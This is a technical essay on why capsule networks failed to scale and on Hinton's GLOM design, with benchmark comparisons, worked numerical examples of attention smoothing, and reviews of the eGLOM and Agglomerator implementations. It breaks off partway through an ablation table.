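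Restricting votes to a small neighbourhood reduces the number of matrix multiplications, but it remains high. *STAR-CAPS* (Ahmed and Torresani, 2019) gives the number as k² × n × m at each position, for a layer with n types of part and m types of whole in which each whole receives votes from a k × k neighbourhood. The EM network, with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods and 32 types each of part and whole, therefore needs 9,216 multiplications per position.

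### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

*Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data* (Xi, Bing and Jin, 2017) was the first attempt to improve on the 2017 results for CIFAR-10, and appeared within weeks of them. It started from the MNIST network and tested a series of changes. The unmodified network reached 68.9% accuracy after 50 rounds of training. Doubling the number of primary capsule types lowered this to 64.7%, and adding a second convolutional layer raised it to 69.3%. The best result, 71.5%, came from four networks with two convolutional layers each.

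These figures are a poor measure of how well capsules could do, because an ensemble of seven networks by Sabour and colleagues had already reached 89.4% accuracy. Xi and colleagues had limited computing power and stopped training early. Their reconstructions of the photographs were blurry, and they suspected that a decoder suited to flat digits guides training poorly when the images show solid objects from different sides.

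Later networks did better, mostly with more layers. DeepCaps (2019) stacks 16 convolutional capsule layers, with connections that skip some of them. *Training Deep Capsule Networks with Residual Connections* (2021) lists DeepCaps at 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a 2025 comparison lists it at 91.0%; the higher figure may be for an ensemble. Efficient-CapsNet (2021) is much smaller, with only about 160,000 weights and a routing procedure that needs no iterations. *WideCaps* (2021) reports 96.0% for a network with attention in both the convolutional layers and the capsules, though its designers tuned every change on CIFAR-10 itself.

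| Network | Year | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, four networks | 2017 | 71.5% |
| Sabour and colleagues, seven networks | 2017 | 89.4% |
| STAR-Caps | 2019 | 91.2% |
| DeepCaps | 2019 | 91.0% or 92.7% |
| Tsai and colleagues, with residual blocks | 2020 | 95.1% |
| Efficient-CapsNet, rerun in 2025 | 2021 | 77.8% |
| WideCaps | 2021 | 96.0% |
| MSPCaps | 2025 | 92.9% |

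*Training Deep Capsule Networks with Residual Connections* puts the accuracy of good CNNs at 97%. The two capsule networks that come close to that both also use elaborate non-capsule layers.

ImageNet is a much harder test, and the best capsule network result on it that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find came from STAR-Caps. It classified 60.07% of the validation images correctly, and the right class was among its top five predictions for 85.66%. Ahmed and Torresani knew of nobody who had trained an EM routing network on ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-100, the EM routing network they trained failed to converge and stayed at 19% accuracy, while STAR-Caps reached 67.7%.

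Mitterreiter and colleagues (2023) compared the 60.07% with 90.88% for a transformer and 90.02% for a CNN. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the capsules, because Ahmed and Torresani did not train an ordinary network of similar size on ImageNet.

It is also doubtful whether STAR-Caps tests the original idea. Its layers work like this:

1. Each part multiplies its pose by a single matrix, which is the same for all wholes.
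2. For each whole, a small convolutional network turns the result into a matrix of attention weights.
3. Another small network decides whether to connect the part to that whole at all.
4. The whole's pose is the weighted sum of what the connected parts send, with weights that sum to 1 over the parts.

The first step removes the separate votes and much of the computation they required. No step compares the predictions of different parts, and a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, pointed out that its routing is not determined by whether votes agree. In the last step the parts compete for a whole, as in a transformer, so assigning a part to one whole does not make it less available to another, and there is no explaining away.

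STAR-Caps handled unfamiliar viewpoints about as well as EM routing. On the smallNORB azimuth test, it classified 86.3% of images correctly, compared with 86.5% for EM routing and 80.0% for the old baseline CNN. Agreement therefore made no visible difference on the test meant to show its value, and STAR-Caps, the one capsule design with a respectable ImageNet result, did not use it.

### Capsule research in 2025

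Researchers still publish new capsule networks, but they usually test them on the datasets used in 2017. Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested *MSPCaps* on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10. A ResNet-style CNN produces feature maps at three resolutions, and the network makes one capsule from each 4 × 4 patch of each map. It therefore has 64 + 16 + 4 = 84 primary capsules instead of 1,152, and far fewer votes. The routing compares votes from a fine map with votes from the coarser map at the same place, and gives more weight to coarse capsules that agree with some fine capsule.

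The larger version reached 92.88% on CIFAR-10. The same network with the 2017 routing reached 92.56%, so eight years of work on routing made a difference of about 0.3 points here. In the smaller version, the difference was 1.25 points. Hu and colleagues present their results as the best among capsule networks, but their comparison leaves out WideCaps and the network of Tsai and colleagues with residual blocks. It includes only Tsai and colleagues' simpler network, which reached 85.2%. Hu and colleagues also did not test their CNN layers without capsules.

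Rahoof, Chaturvedi and Shafique (2025), in *FastCaps*, tried to make the 2017 network run on a cheap reconfigurable chip. They used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The original network processed 5 images a second. Removing over 99% of the convolutional detectors' weights raised this to 82 on MNIST, and simplifying the exponentials and divisions in the routing raised it to 1,351. Rahoof and colleagues say that removing the weights reduced accuracy by less than 1%, but losing even half a percentage point would triple the number of mistakes made by a network with an error of 0.25%.

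This makes capsules more practical for small devices, but classifying digits quickly on a chip is no evidence that the design can handle complex photographs.

### Computation that suits the hardware badly

One explanation for the lack of large capsule networks is that the available chips and software were designed for other kinds of computation. Barham and Isard argued this in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), partly from their own experience with capsules. Machine learning runs mostly on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications at once. Their makers heavily optimize a few standard operations, such as large matrix products and ordinary convolutions, and anything else can be much slower.

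A convolutional capsule layer multiplies huge numbers of small matrices over overlapping neighbourhoods, which is not a standard operation. Barham and Isard found that the best way to run it in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main software frameworks, was to rearrange the data to fit the existing operations, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reported that their capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the weights of their CNN, but was much slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

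*CapsAcc* (2018) found that on a graphics processor, the class capsule layer took about ten times as long as the layers before it, and that squashing was the slowest step. The layer sizes of the 2017 network imply about 191 million multiplications in the primary capsule layer and fewer than 3 million in the class capsule layer. The class capsule layer is still slower because routing consists of many small steps that must run in sequence.

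Better software recovers part of the loss. Barham and Isard tried a compiler called Tensor Comprehensions, which searched for 17 minutes and found code for a capsule operation that beat a handwritten version, but a network contains many such operations. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018) used the same compiler to make training 2.2 times faster. Others designed special chips. Existing accelerators still did not support capsule operations when *NASCaps* (2020), a method for finding accurate, efficient capsule networks, was developed.

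There is good evidence that capsules were slow for their amount of arithmetic, but it is less certain that this is why they failed. If speed had been the only obstacle, capsules should have clearly beaten CNNs on small images, where they were practical to train, but they did not do so on CIFAR-10. An indirect version of Barham and Isard's argument is harder to rule out. Slow experiments discourage researchers, so capsules got fewer attempts at improvement than CNNs did, and a better design may have gone undiscovered.

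### Depth

CNNs became much better at recognising photographs as researchers added layers, whereas deeper capsule networks often failed to train. When Xi and colleagues added a second layer of routing, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.11%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. That was a single short run, but Paik and colleagues also saw no benefit from stacking up to five capsule layers. The dead capsules that Mitterreiter and colleagues found in the middle layers may explain these failures.

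Xi and colleagues also tried a squashing function that responds more strongly to short vectors, but it did far worse than the original. Mitterreiter and colleagues later used the same function in their deep networks because it made stacking layers possible.

DeepCaps is the main counterexample, because it trained with 16 capsule layers. *NASCaps* describes the skip connection in DeepCaps as a remedy for vanishing gradients, the shrinking of the training signal as it passes back through many layers. Skip connections had already made very deep CNNs trainable. DeepCaps outperformed a single 2017 network by at least 6 points on CIFAR-10, although the two networks differed in more than depth. Depth was therefore a real but partly solvable problem for the plain 2017 design, and solving it did not bring capsules level with CNNs.

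### Too little gain, and then transformers

Air Street Press lists heavy computing requirements, sensitivity to initial settings and a lack of pre-trained models as reasons capsules never caught on. It suggests that researchers might have accepted these drawbacks if capsules had performed better than CNNs in practice. Researchers could also deal with many of the weaknesses of CNNs in simpler ways, such as training on distorted copies of the images.

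The article is an opinion piece without measurements, but experiments support its main point. CNNs with suitable layers matched or beat the 2017 capsule network even on overlapping and distorted digits. On photographs, the most accurate capsule networks relied on residual blocks or attention, so a researcher who already had those components had no strong reason to add capsules.

This explains the outcome better than hardware does, since it also applies to the small datasets on which hardware was no obstacle. The two are connected, though, because a modest gain that may otherwise be worth having is not worth it if the network trains several times more slowly.

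Transformers are often cited as part of the reason capsule networks did not scale. They offered much of what made capsules attractive, because in attention, too, the image determines which vectors combine. In the first Hacker News discussion of the paper that introduced transformers, one reader asked what they could do for capsule networks. Capsule designers soon borrowed from transformers in STAR-Caps, Efficient-CapsNet and the network of Tsai and colleagues.

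Transformers gave people interested in capsules another architecture to work on, but they can only partly explain why capsule networks did not scale, because the problems appeared first. The original capsule network already performed poorly on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and Paik and colleagues published their negative results in 2019, a year before the Vision Transformer made transformers a serious alternative for images.

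### The eye and the headlight

In February 2021, Hinton wrote that capsules had succeeded on small datasets only "with considerable effort" and had not scaled well to larger ones. He contrasted them with practical ideas like transformers, "which just want to work". He cited Barham and Isard for the failure to scale, but he thought the fundamental weakness was the way capsules represent types of part.

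Capsules model the possible parts as a mixture, so each part belongs to exactly one type from a fixed list. A car's headlight and a person's eye must therefore either share one capsule or have separate ones.

A short list of capsule types may be enough for ten digits made from a few strokes. Photographs from a thousand classes contain many more parts that partly resemble each other, so they require more types, and the number of matrices grows faster than the number of types. The EM network has 32 types per layer and needs 9,216 matrices between two layers. With ten times as many types in both layers, it would need 921,600.

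A distributed representation doesn't need a list of every kind of part, because it describes a part by a combination of features, such as round, shiny and one of a pair. Twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish about a million kinds of part, and the network can apply most of what it has learned about one kind to another that shares most of its features.

The argument is persuasive about the design Hinton described, but less so about the networks people trained. A capsule outputs several numbers, and in the 2017 network one of them could distinguish eyes from headlights. The vote is a matrix times that output, so the same capsule could vote strongly for a face in one image and for a car in another. In the deep networks of Mitterreiter and colleagues, every primary capsule was active for every image, so those capsules evidently did not each detect a single type of part. Hinton offered no experiment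 that separates this weakness from the others.

Hinton considered a remedy within the capsule framework, which was to make all capsules "universal". Each capsule could represent any type of part, and its activity would encode which type it had found. Adam Kosiorek had suggested this to him in 2019. Hinton hesitated because making the capsules identical creates a new problem. When a part could go to any of several object capsules, nothing distinguishes them, so the network needs a way to break the tie. He later wrote that he had failed to see the importance of the idea.

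Hinton eventually solved this by giving every location in the image its own universal capsules, one for each level of the hierarchy. The location then determines which capsules represent what is there, so the network does not have to choose among interchangeable capsules or route parts to wholes.

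## GLOM: islands of identical vectors in place of routing

Hinton named the new design GLOM, after the slang phrase "glom together". He opened the 2021 paper with a warning that it "does not describe a working system", and he kept the warning in the abstract when *Neural Computation* published the article in 2023. In a Stanford talk, *Represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, he called the design "vaporware". The paper's case for GLOM is therefore almost entirely an argument about what such a network should do. Others have built networks on the idea, including Garau (2022) in *Interpretable Part Whole Hierarchies and Conceptual Semantic Relationships in Neural Networks*, but Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still describe an implementation as "elusive".

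### Columns, levels and islands

GLOM divides the image into a grid of locations, which can be single pixels or small patches, and gives each location a column. A column is a stack of vectors, one for each level of the part-whole hierarchy. Hinton suggests about five levels. At a location on someone's pupil, the vectors might describe a pupil, an eye, a face, a person and a street scene, from bottom to top. A location on the same person's chin would have different vectors at the two lowest levels and the same vectors at the other three.

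Locations with nearly the same vector at one level form an island of agreement, which represents one node of the parse tree. In an image of a face, the face island covers all the locations on the face, and the eye island, one level down, covers some of the same locations. This overlap is enough to show that the eye is part of the face, so the network needs no pointers or coupling coefficients to record this. For another image, the same columns form different islands and therefore a different tree, without any change to the wiring.

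An island can also consist of separate pieces. If a lamp post hides the middle of a dog, the head and the tail can still share a vector at the object level.

All the locations on an object can have the same vector only if it describes the object as a whole. Hinton gives the example of an object with some pale green parts and some mauve ones. At the object level, the vector at every location represents the compound colour "pale-green-or-mauve". Likewise, the object-level vectors at the nose and the mouth both represent the shape of the whole face.

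The vector also describes what kind of thing is present, so an eye and a headlight can have similar vectors without being the same part. This avoids the choice that troubled Hinton about capsules.

### Four contributions to each update

An ordinary convolutional network looks at the image and supplies the lowest-level vectors. GLOM then treats a still image as a video whose frames are all identical, and updates every vector at each time step. The new vector for level L at some location is a weighted average of four contributions, all based on the previous step:

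1. The bottom-up network's prediction from the vector at the level below. A nostril in a certain pose, for example, predicts a nose in a certain pose.
2. The top-down network's prediction from the vector at the level above, such as the nose that a face predicts.
3. The previous vector for level L at the same location.
4. An average of the level L vectors at nearby locations, in which similar vectors count for more.

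The bottom-up and top-down networks each have several hidden layers, because the part-whole transformation depends on what the part is. All columns use the same networks, though different pairs of levels may have different ones. Only the fourth contribution connects one location to another, and it has no learned weights.

The weights of the four contributions should change as the network settles. At first, the bottom-up prediction is the most reliable because the other vectors contain little information about the image. Later, the predictions from above and from nearby locations improve and should count for more.

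### How one face vector predicts both a nose and a mouth

The top-down network has to predict different parts from the same face vector, which it can do because it also receives the location it is predicting for. A network that takes a shared code and a location, and outputs what belongs at that location, is called a neural field.

Hinton illustrates this with a row of pixels whose brightness increases steadily from left to right. Every pixel can have the same code, (a, b), because a decoder given the pixel's position x can compute its brightness as ax + b. If a = 2 and b = 10, the pixel at position 3 has brightness 16 and the pixel at position 4 has brightness 18.

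A face works in the same way. Suppose the face vector encodes an upright face with its origin at (50, 40) and a scale of 10 pixels per unit, as in the example used earlier for votes. To find out which part belongs at an image location, the network has to convert the location into the face's own coordinates:

position in the face = R⁻¹ · (location − origin) / s

where s is the scale and R is the face's rotation. The location (50, 40) becomes (0, 0), where the nose belongs, so the network predicts a nose vector. The location (50, 60) becomes (0, 2), so it predicts a mouth vector. If the face makes a quarter turn clockwise, the location (30, 40) becomes (0, 2), and the mouth is predicted there instead.

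This is the reverse of the mouth's vote, so GLOM uses both senses in which a whole can explain its parts. The formula isn't programmed into the networks. They have to learn something equivalent, with the pose spread over many numbers in the vector.

Hinton points out that computing the parts, instead of following a pointer to each one, lets the network take advantage of regularities in the object. The legs of a centipede add little to what the network must learn, as long as any changes along the body are predictable. A left-right symmetry aligned with the object's coordinate frame nearly halves the capacity the top-down network needs.

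### How smoothing forms islands

If L_x is the level L vector at location x, the weight that x gives to the vector at location y is

w_xy = exp(β L_x · L_y) / Σ_z exp(β L_x · L_z)

where z runs over the locations that x attends to. The parameter β sets how strongly the average favours similar vectors. With β = 0 all the locations count equally, and with a very large β only the most similar ones count.

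Take three locations with the vectors (1, 0), (0.9, 0.436) and (0, 1), and let β be 5. Each location attends to all three, including itself. For the first location, the scalar products are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the exponentials are about 148, 90 and 1. It therefore gives 62% of the weight to itself, 38% to the second location and 0.4% to the third. Its new vector is

0.620 · (1, 0) + 0.376 · (0.9, 0.436) + 0.004 · (0, 1) ≈ (0.958, 0.168)

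The same calculation gives (0.904, 0.298) for the second location and (0.057, 0.962) for the third. The cosine between the first two vectors has risen from 0.90 to 0.99, so they almost form an island. The second vector has also moved away from the third, with their cosine falling from 0.44 to 0.37.

However, the cosine between the first and third vectors has risen from 0 to 0.23, although they had nothing in common. Repeating the smoothing without the other three contributions makes this worse:

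| Smoothing steps | Cosine of first and second | Cosine of first and third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Two locations form a clear island after two steps, but all three have merged after five. The merging speeds up because averaging shortens the vectors, which makes their scalar products smaller and the weights more even. Sharper attention slows the merging. With β = 20, one step raises the first cosine only to 0.94 and the second only to 0.05.

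Mathematicians have studied a simplified model of transformers that uses nearly the same rule, with continuous time and every vector kept at length 1. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews proofs that in three or more dimensions, the vectors end up in a single cluster from almost any starting point. They converge exponentially fast if they all start in the same half of the sphere, as the three vectors here do.

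The merger can take a very long time, though. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues proved in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) that well-separated clusters persist for a time that grows exponentially with β. In their simulation of five vectors on a circle with β = 4, two clusters had formed by about time 9 and were still separate at about time 356. GLOM's islands need to last only until the network has finished interpreting the image, and Hinton suggests that β could increase as the network settles.

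The other contributions also help keep islands apart. Suppose half of each new vector comes from smoothing and the other half from a bottom-up prediction that stays at the vector's original value. The cosine between the first two vectors then settles at about 0.97, and between the first and third at about 0.24. The island is slightly less uniform, but the third location never joins it.

### Training without collapse

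GLOM would learn by filling in missing regions of images, much as the language model BERT learns by filling in missing words. The network receives an image with some patches removed, settles for several steps, and outputs the complete image. Training then passes the error back through all the steps and levels. Hinton said a toy version trained this way settled for about ten steps.

This task makes the vectors preserve information about the image, and recognising a familiar object should help to fill in the missing part. But Hinton acknowledged that the task does not make locations on the same object share a vector. He therefore added a second goal of making the bottom-up and top-down predictions for each vector agree with the "consensus", the weighted average of all four contributions. The consensus includes the vectors at similar locations nearby, so training the networks to predict it should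 make islands more uniform.

The same goal can also cause collapse. In the last example, the third location stayed separate because its bottom-up prediction was fixed at (0, 1). Its consensus was about (0.11, 0.91), slightly closer to the other two vectors. Training would move the prediction towards that consensus, which would bring the next consensus closer still. If nothing opposed this, the three locations would eventually agree whatever the image showed. The network could also satisfy the agreement goal by making all its vectors tiny, and use very large weights to reconstruct the image from them.

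The standard defence is contrastive learning, which trains a network on pairs that should agree, usually two crops of the same image, and pairs that should differ, usually crops of different images. Hinton argues that this makes no sense for objects. If one crop contains a cat and a chair, and another contains the chair and a lamp, the two crops should have the same vector for the scene but not for the object.

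At the object level, two locations should have matching vectors only if they belong to the same object. The network has no labels showing which locations belong together, and the islands are meant to reveal this. GLOM would estimate it from the similarity of the current vectors. This could work if the first guesses are mostly right, but if the vectors for a shadow initially resemble those for the object beside it, training may strengthen the mistake.

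Hinton thought that negative examples might be unnecessary. In ordinary contrastive learning, two random crops usually can't agree perfectly, and the remaining error pushes the vectors towards collapse. In GLOM, attention determines which other locations a location should agree with. Once it attends almost entirely to its own island, it can reach agreement, and the pressure to collapse disappears. Hinton also expected the reconstruction task to help, along with normalisation, which keeps vectors from shrinking.

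This argument depends on sharp attention. In the worked example, the third location gives 6% of its weight to the other two when β = 5, so some pressure remains. When β = 20, it gives them about 0.001%. But attention that sharp does less to bring similar vectors together, so it has to come after the islands have mostly formed.

There was little evidence either way in 2021. In preliminary experiments on MNIST with contrastive learning, Hinton found that the vectors collapsed fairly slowly without negative examples, and that a little training on negative examples quickly restored performance. These experiments did not test a full GLOM. Modi and Rawat found that contrastive learning on patches and reconstructing hidden regions were both too slow in their related design. They also reported a form of collapse between levels, in which a part and its whole get the same vector and the hierarchy disappears.

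### Predictions that sharpen over time

EM routing never revises the votes, so it handles ambiguous parts poorly, such as a circle that could be either eye of a face. Suppose the face is upright and each eye is 10 pixels from its centre line. If the circle is at horizontal position 40, the centre line is at either 30 or 50. A capsule that casts a single vote can choose one of these and often be wrong, or it can vote for the average, 40, which is wrong whichever eye the circle is.

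In GLOM, the face-level vector at the circle's location can represent both possibilities. Hinton proposes that each neuron represents a broad bump in log probability over the possible identities and poses. Adding two neurons' activities then amounts to multiplying two probability distributions, so several broadly tuned neurons can together represent a distribution with one narrow peak or with two peaks.

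Say that the circle initially gives each centre line a probability of 0.5, and a nearby mouth gives 50 a probability of 0.9 and 30 a probability of 0.1. GLOM combines the two with a geometric mean. If both count equally, the result is

√(0.5 · 0.9) / (√(0.5 · 0.9) + √(0.5 · 0.1)) = 0.75

for the centre line at 50. The face vector now predicts that the circle is probably the eye to the left of the centre line, and the vector for the circle changes accordingly. If its next bottom-up prediction starts from 0.75 and the mouth's opinion stays the same, the following steps give 0.84 and 0.87. The circle has become an eye on a particular side without any single part having determined this at the start.

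Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would raise the result to 0.9 after one step and 0.99 after two, without any new evidence. The contributions are not independent, because they all come from the same image and from earlier versions of each other. Hinton chose the geometric mean to prevent this overconfidence, and in the example it keeps certainty about the circle from exceeding certainty about the mouth.

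Hinton says GLOM differs from EM routing because it forms clusters instead of discovering them in fixed data. When the number of clusters is unknown, EM may have to split or merge them explicitly. GLOM starts with every location as its own island, and the number of islands falls as the vectors converge.

But because the data change to fit the clusters, final agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent votes. Hinton calls the islands "echo chambers". If several locations start with the same wrong interpretation, they can pull an ambiguous neighbour toward it. Only the image, through the bottom-up predictions, can correct them, and the design doesn't guarantee that it will. EM routing also reduces the free energy, whereas no such objective has been proven for GLOM's complete update.

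### Why every location keeps a copy

If a face covers a thousand locations, GLOM stores the face's vector a thousand times, whereas a programmer would store it once. Hinton argues that the copies are useful because the network hasn't yet determined at the start which locations belong together. Since each location has its own copy, one near the edge of a face can hold a blend of the face's vector and the background's until the other contributions determine which one it belongs to.

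In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated vectors of the same length are almost at right angles. Their average has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them and close to 0 with a third, unrelated vector. The blend therefore still resembles both candidates, so the blended location can respond to both.

Copies also reduce the computation needed for long-range attention. At the higher levels, a location should attend to distant locations, but it only needs to sample one or two from each island because all the locations in an island hold the same information. One distant sample can outweigh many nearby ones if it is more relevant. With β = 5, a single vector with a scalar product of 1 gets twice as much weight as ten vectors with scalar products of 0.4 combined. Each location could then sample the same number of others at every level, from a wider area at the higher levels, without more computation.

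### GLOM as a restricted transformer

If each time step of GLOM is treated as a layer, the result is a transformer with several restrictions:

| | Standard transformer | GLOM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different in each layer | The same at every step |
| Attention | Learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value | The vector itself serves as all three |
| Parallel parts of the vector | Several attention heads, free to specialise in any way | One section for each level of the hierarchy |
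| Communication within a location | A network mixes the whole vector | Each level exchanges predictions only with the levels directly above and below |
| Relations between parts | Attention can learn them directly | The bottom-up and top-down networks learn how each part relates to its whole |

The change to attention is the most important one. In a standard transformer, a possible mouth could send a query for a nose in the right pose, and the nose would return a value that supports a mouth. The mouth would need another query for an eye, and each exchange would require its own change of coordinates. Five kinds of facial part have 20 such relations, counting each direction separately.

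In GLOM, the mouth, the nose and the eye each predict a face, and the network only has to compare the predictions. Hinton took this idea from capsules. The predictions all describe the same face in the same pose, so comparing them doesn't require separate queries, keys and values. Five kinds of part need five relations from part to face and five from face to part.

The restriction also removes some of a transformer's abilities. In GLOM, one location can strongly influence another only if their vectors are already similar at some level. A transformer could learn to use a shadow as evidence about the object casting it, even if the two have very different vectors. GLOM would have to represent them as parts of a common whole. Boundaries are also difficult, because an edge that runs past two neighbouring locations can affect whether they belong together. Hinton wrote that much more work was needed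 to include boundaries in the attention mechanism.

### What the design costs

GLOM has to run its networks at every location. A 14 × 14 grid with five levels requires 196 × 8 = 1,568 network evaluations per step, since each column makes four upward and four downward predictions. Ten steps require 15,680, and many of those at the higher levels will produce nearly the same result. However, the computer uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. Hinton considers this a big advantage, and it should suit existing chips better than the millions of separate small matrices in a capsule network.

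Hinton is more concerned that a brain could not copy weights between columns and would have to learn the same knowledge separately at each one. He speculates that columns could teach each other through the consensus, and that sleep could supply the negative examples. Communications of the ACM reports that he had no learning procedure for GLOM that was more biologically plausible than backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks.

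A location can belong to only one thing at each level, so GLOM can't represent a window and the reflection in it at the same time. It would have to attend to one and then the other. The number of levels is also fixed, so to examine the details of an iris, the network would have to shift its levels so that the face becomes the scene. Because the vectors need several steps to settle, Hinton accepts that GLOM could not correctly interpret a complicated shape in a rapidly changing image.

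The vectors must also be able to represent every whole that an ambiguous part might belong to. A circle may be an eye or a car's wheel, in many different poses. Hinton described this requirement as a drawback of resolving ambiguity at the level of the whole. He said that preserving such ambiguity was difficult, though it had worked in a toy example.

GLOM also gives up the explicit pose matrices of EM routing, so its networks have to learn the effects of viewpoint from examples. Hinton defends this by arguing that the networks will have seen many kinds of object from many angles, and that a new object will resemble the same mixture of familiar ones from every angle. He admits that the same argument applies to CNNs, but he thinks GLOM, unlike CNNs, has to learn the correct part-whole transformations, since otherwise the predictions from different parts would not match and averaging them would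 be useless.

That last step is plausible but only holds for viewpoints seen in training. A flexible network could make the predictions match at those viewpoints without learning a rule that extends to others. EM routing was less prone to this because a 4 × 4 matrix can't represent arbitrary exceptions. Whether GLOM generalises better than a CNN therefore has to be tested, and Hinton wrote in 2021 that he was working on a project to do so.

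### Whether the islands can be read

Hinton claims that if GLOM can be made to work, it "should significantly improve the interpretability" of transformer-like networks. He does not expect single neurons to have simple meanings, because each one covers a broad range of identities and poses in order to represent uncertainty, and he considers it an open problem whether anyone could work out what they encode. But he writes that it "should still be trivial" to find islands of nearly identical vectors, and therefore easy to see how the network has parsed an image.

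Islands would be easy to find if they were as distinct as Hinton hopes. One could compare the vectors at each level and group locations whose vectors have a cosine similarity above some threshold. After one smoothing step in the worked example, any threshold between 0.37 and 0.98 gives the same two groups. No comparable method exists for the 2017 capsule network, where thousands of slightly different coupling coefficients must be rounded to produce a tree.

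Island boundaries are less clear when vectors change gradually. Suppose seven locations in a row have vectors each rotated 10 degrees further than the last. Every neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.98, but the first and last have a cosine of only 0.5. The row is one island if one compares only neighbours, but several if one compares all pairs. The hierarchy is also readable only if the islands nest. GLOM encourages nesting because locations with the same part vector make the same bottom-up prediction for the whole, but contributions from above and from nearby locations can still make their whole-level vectors differ.

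A more basic limitation is that an island shows which locations the network has grouped together, but not what the group means. If 40 locations covering a face in a photograph share a vector at the third level, an observer may call the group a face, but the network could have grouped them by skin colour, texture or distance from the camera. Nothing in the training assigns the third level to faces, and the names in Hinton's examples are only illustrations. To find out what the vector means, a researcher would have to compare it across many images or train a classifier on it, as with an ordinary network.

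Islands can also form regardless of the image's structure, because smoothing makes nearby vectors agree even in an untrained network. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the idealised smoothing rule to the language model GPT-2. The rule accounts for how the vectors come together when GPT-2 has random weights, but not for the trained model, in which a measure of their agreement stays near 0.8 through all twelve layers. An analysis of islands in GLOM would therefore need an untrained network as a control.

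Even a meaningful island might not affect the output. If the face island is a node of the network's parse tree, replacing its vector with that of a face turned to the left should change the predicted positions of the nose and mouth to match. If nothing changes, the island is only a pattern that an observer can see. This test is unusually direct in GLOM because the top-down network is supposed to compute each part from that vector.

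## Attempts to build GLOM and to find islands in other networks

Wholes cover more locations than their parts, so the islands in a trained network should grow from the bottom level to the top, which anyone can check. Hinton saw one advantage in having no working system, because nobody could confuse the quality of the ideas with the quality of an implementation. That confusion is now possible because each version of GLOM built since then changes or omits part of the design, so its results, good or bad, may reflect those changes rather than the original ideas.

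### Ellipses that are ambiguous on their own

In *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022) built a small version of GLOM called eGLOM. They used it to test whether a location can represent many candidate wholes in one vector, and whether simple averaging can then settle on the candidate that several locations share.

Every object in the test consists of five ellipses, arranged for example as a face or a sheep. There are twenty types of object, so a single ellipse could be any of 100 parts, each implying a different pose for the whole. Only the arrangement of all five ellipses identifies the object.

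eGLOM takes a list of ellipses as input, not pixels. Six numbers describe each ellipse's centre, rotation and scale. The image is divided into a grid with at most one ellipse centre per cell, and eGLOM has a column only for cells that contain a centre, so a scene with two objects of five ellipses each has ten columns. Each column has one vector for the ellipse and one for the object.

The bottom-up and top-down networks and the attention between columns follow GLOM's design. At each step, the previous ellipse vector contributes a constant share to the new one. The rest shifts on a fixed schedule, from entirely bottom-up at the first step to entirely top-down at the last.

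The training is very different from what Hinton proposed, because it uses labels. At the last step, every location has to output the class and pose of the object it belongs to. The five locations on one object therefore have the same target, so the labels provide the grouping that GLOM was supposed to learn without them.

eGLOM worked without attention on scenes with one object but needed it for scenes with two, where it succeeded even when the objects overlapped heavily. Culp and colleagues compared eGLOM with an ordinary autoencoder on single objects of twenty types, because the autoencoder did so badly on pairs of them. eGLOM's mean squared error in the whole's pose was 0.000026, compared with 0.010 for the autoencoder, which had more than twice as many weights. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.005 and 0.1 in each number of the pose, where a grid cell is 0.05 wide.

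They also moved and resized one or two ellipses in an object and trained the network to recover the originals. The network still identified the object and largely corrected the altered parts. EM routing could not have done this, because it never revises a vote. This experiment is the best evidence that a whole in a GLOM-like network can improve the description of its parts.

To test unfamiliar viewpoints, Culp and colleagues trained their network on rotations from two opposite quarters of the circle and tested it on the other two. Errors grew as the rotation moved away from the training range, up to the maximum of 45 degrees. The network could still classify the objects and estimate their poses to some extent, while the autoencoder failed at both. This experiment partly fulfils Hinton's promise of a viewpoint test, but it does not compare GLOM with a CNN.

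The network needed at least five steps to settle, and running it for longer could increase the error. Culp and colleagues suspect that this happens because the ellipse descriptions drift from their correct values. Softer attention gave lower errors than sharper attention, whereas Hinton's argument that GLOM could avoid collapse depended on sharp attention. This result need not contradict his argument, because here the labels keep the objects apart.

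Culp and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs a transformer for comparison. Without one, the study shows that attention with no learned weights can find the shared whole, but not that it does so better than ordinary attention. The study also shows grouping at only one level. Each ellipse occupies a single location, so islands can form for objects but not for parts.

### Agglomerator

Garau and three colleagues built Agglomerator, which works on pixels. A small convolutional network turns the image into a grid of 8 × 8 or 7 × 7 locations, and each location has a column of three vectors with 128 numbers each. The columns update for six steps, using learned weights to combine the four contributions that Hinton described.

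Agglomerator first learns to give similar outputs for images of the same class and different outputs for images of different classes, rather than learning to fill in missing regions. The researchers then freeze the network and train a classifier on top of it.

More important for the theory, the top-down network in the published equations receives the vector from the level above but not the location. Without the location, it must predict the same part everywhere on a face island, so its predictions get worse as the island's vectors become more alike. eGLOM had kept the location as an input.

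Agglomerator, with 72 million weights, had an error rate of 11.15% on CIFAR-10 and 40.97% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the older capsule networks and far worse than good CNNs. Its error rate on smallNORB was 0.01%, which would be two or three mistakes among the 24,300 stereo pairs in the standard test set. But Garau and colleagues describe the dataset as having roughly 200,000 images, about four times the number of stereo pairs it contains, so they may not have used the standard test set.

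To see which components mattered, they changed one at a time and trained each version for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full network | 12.8% |
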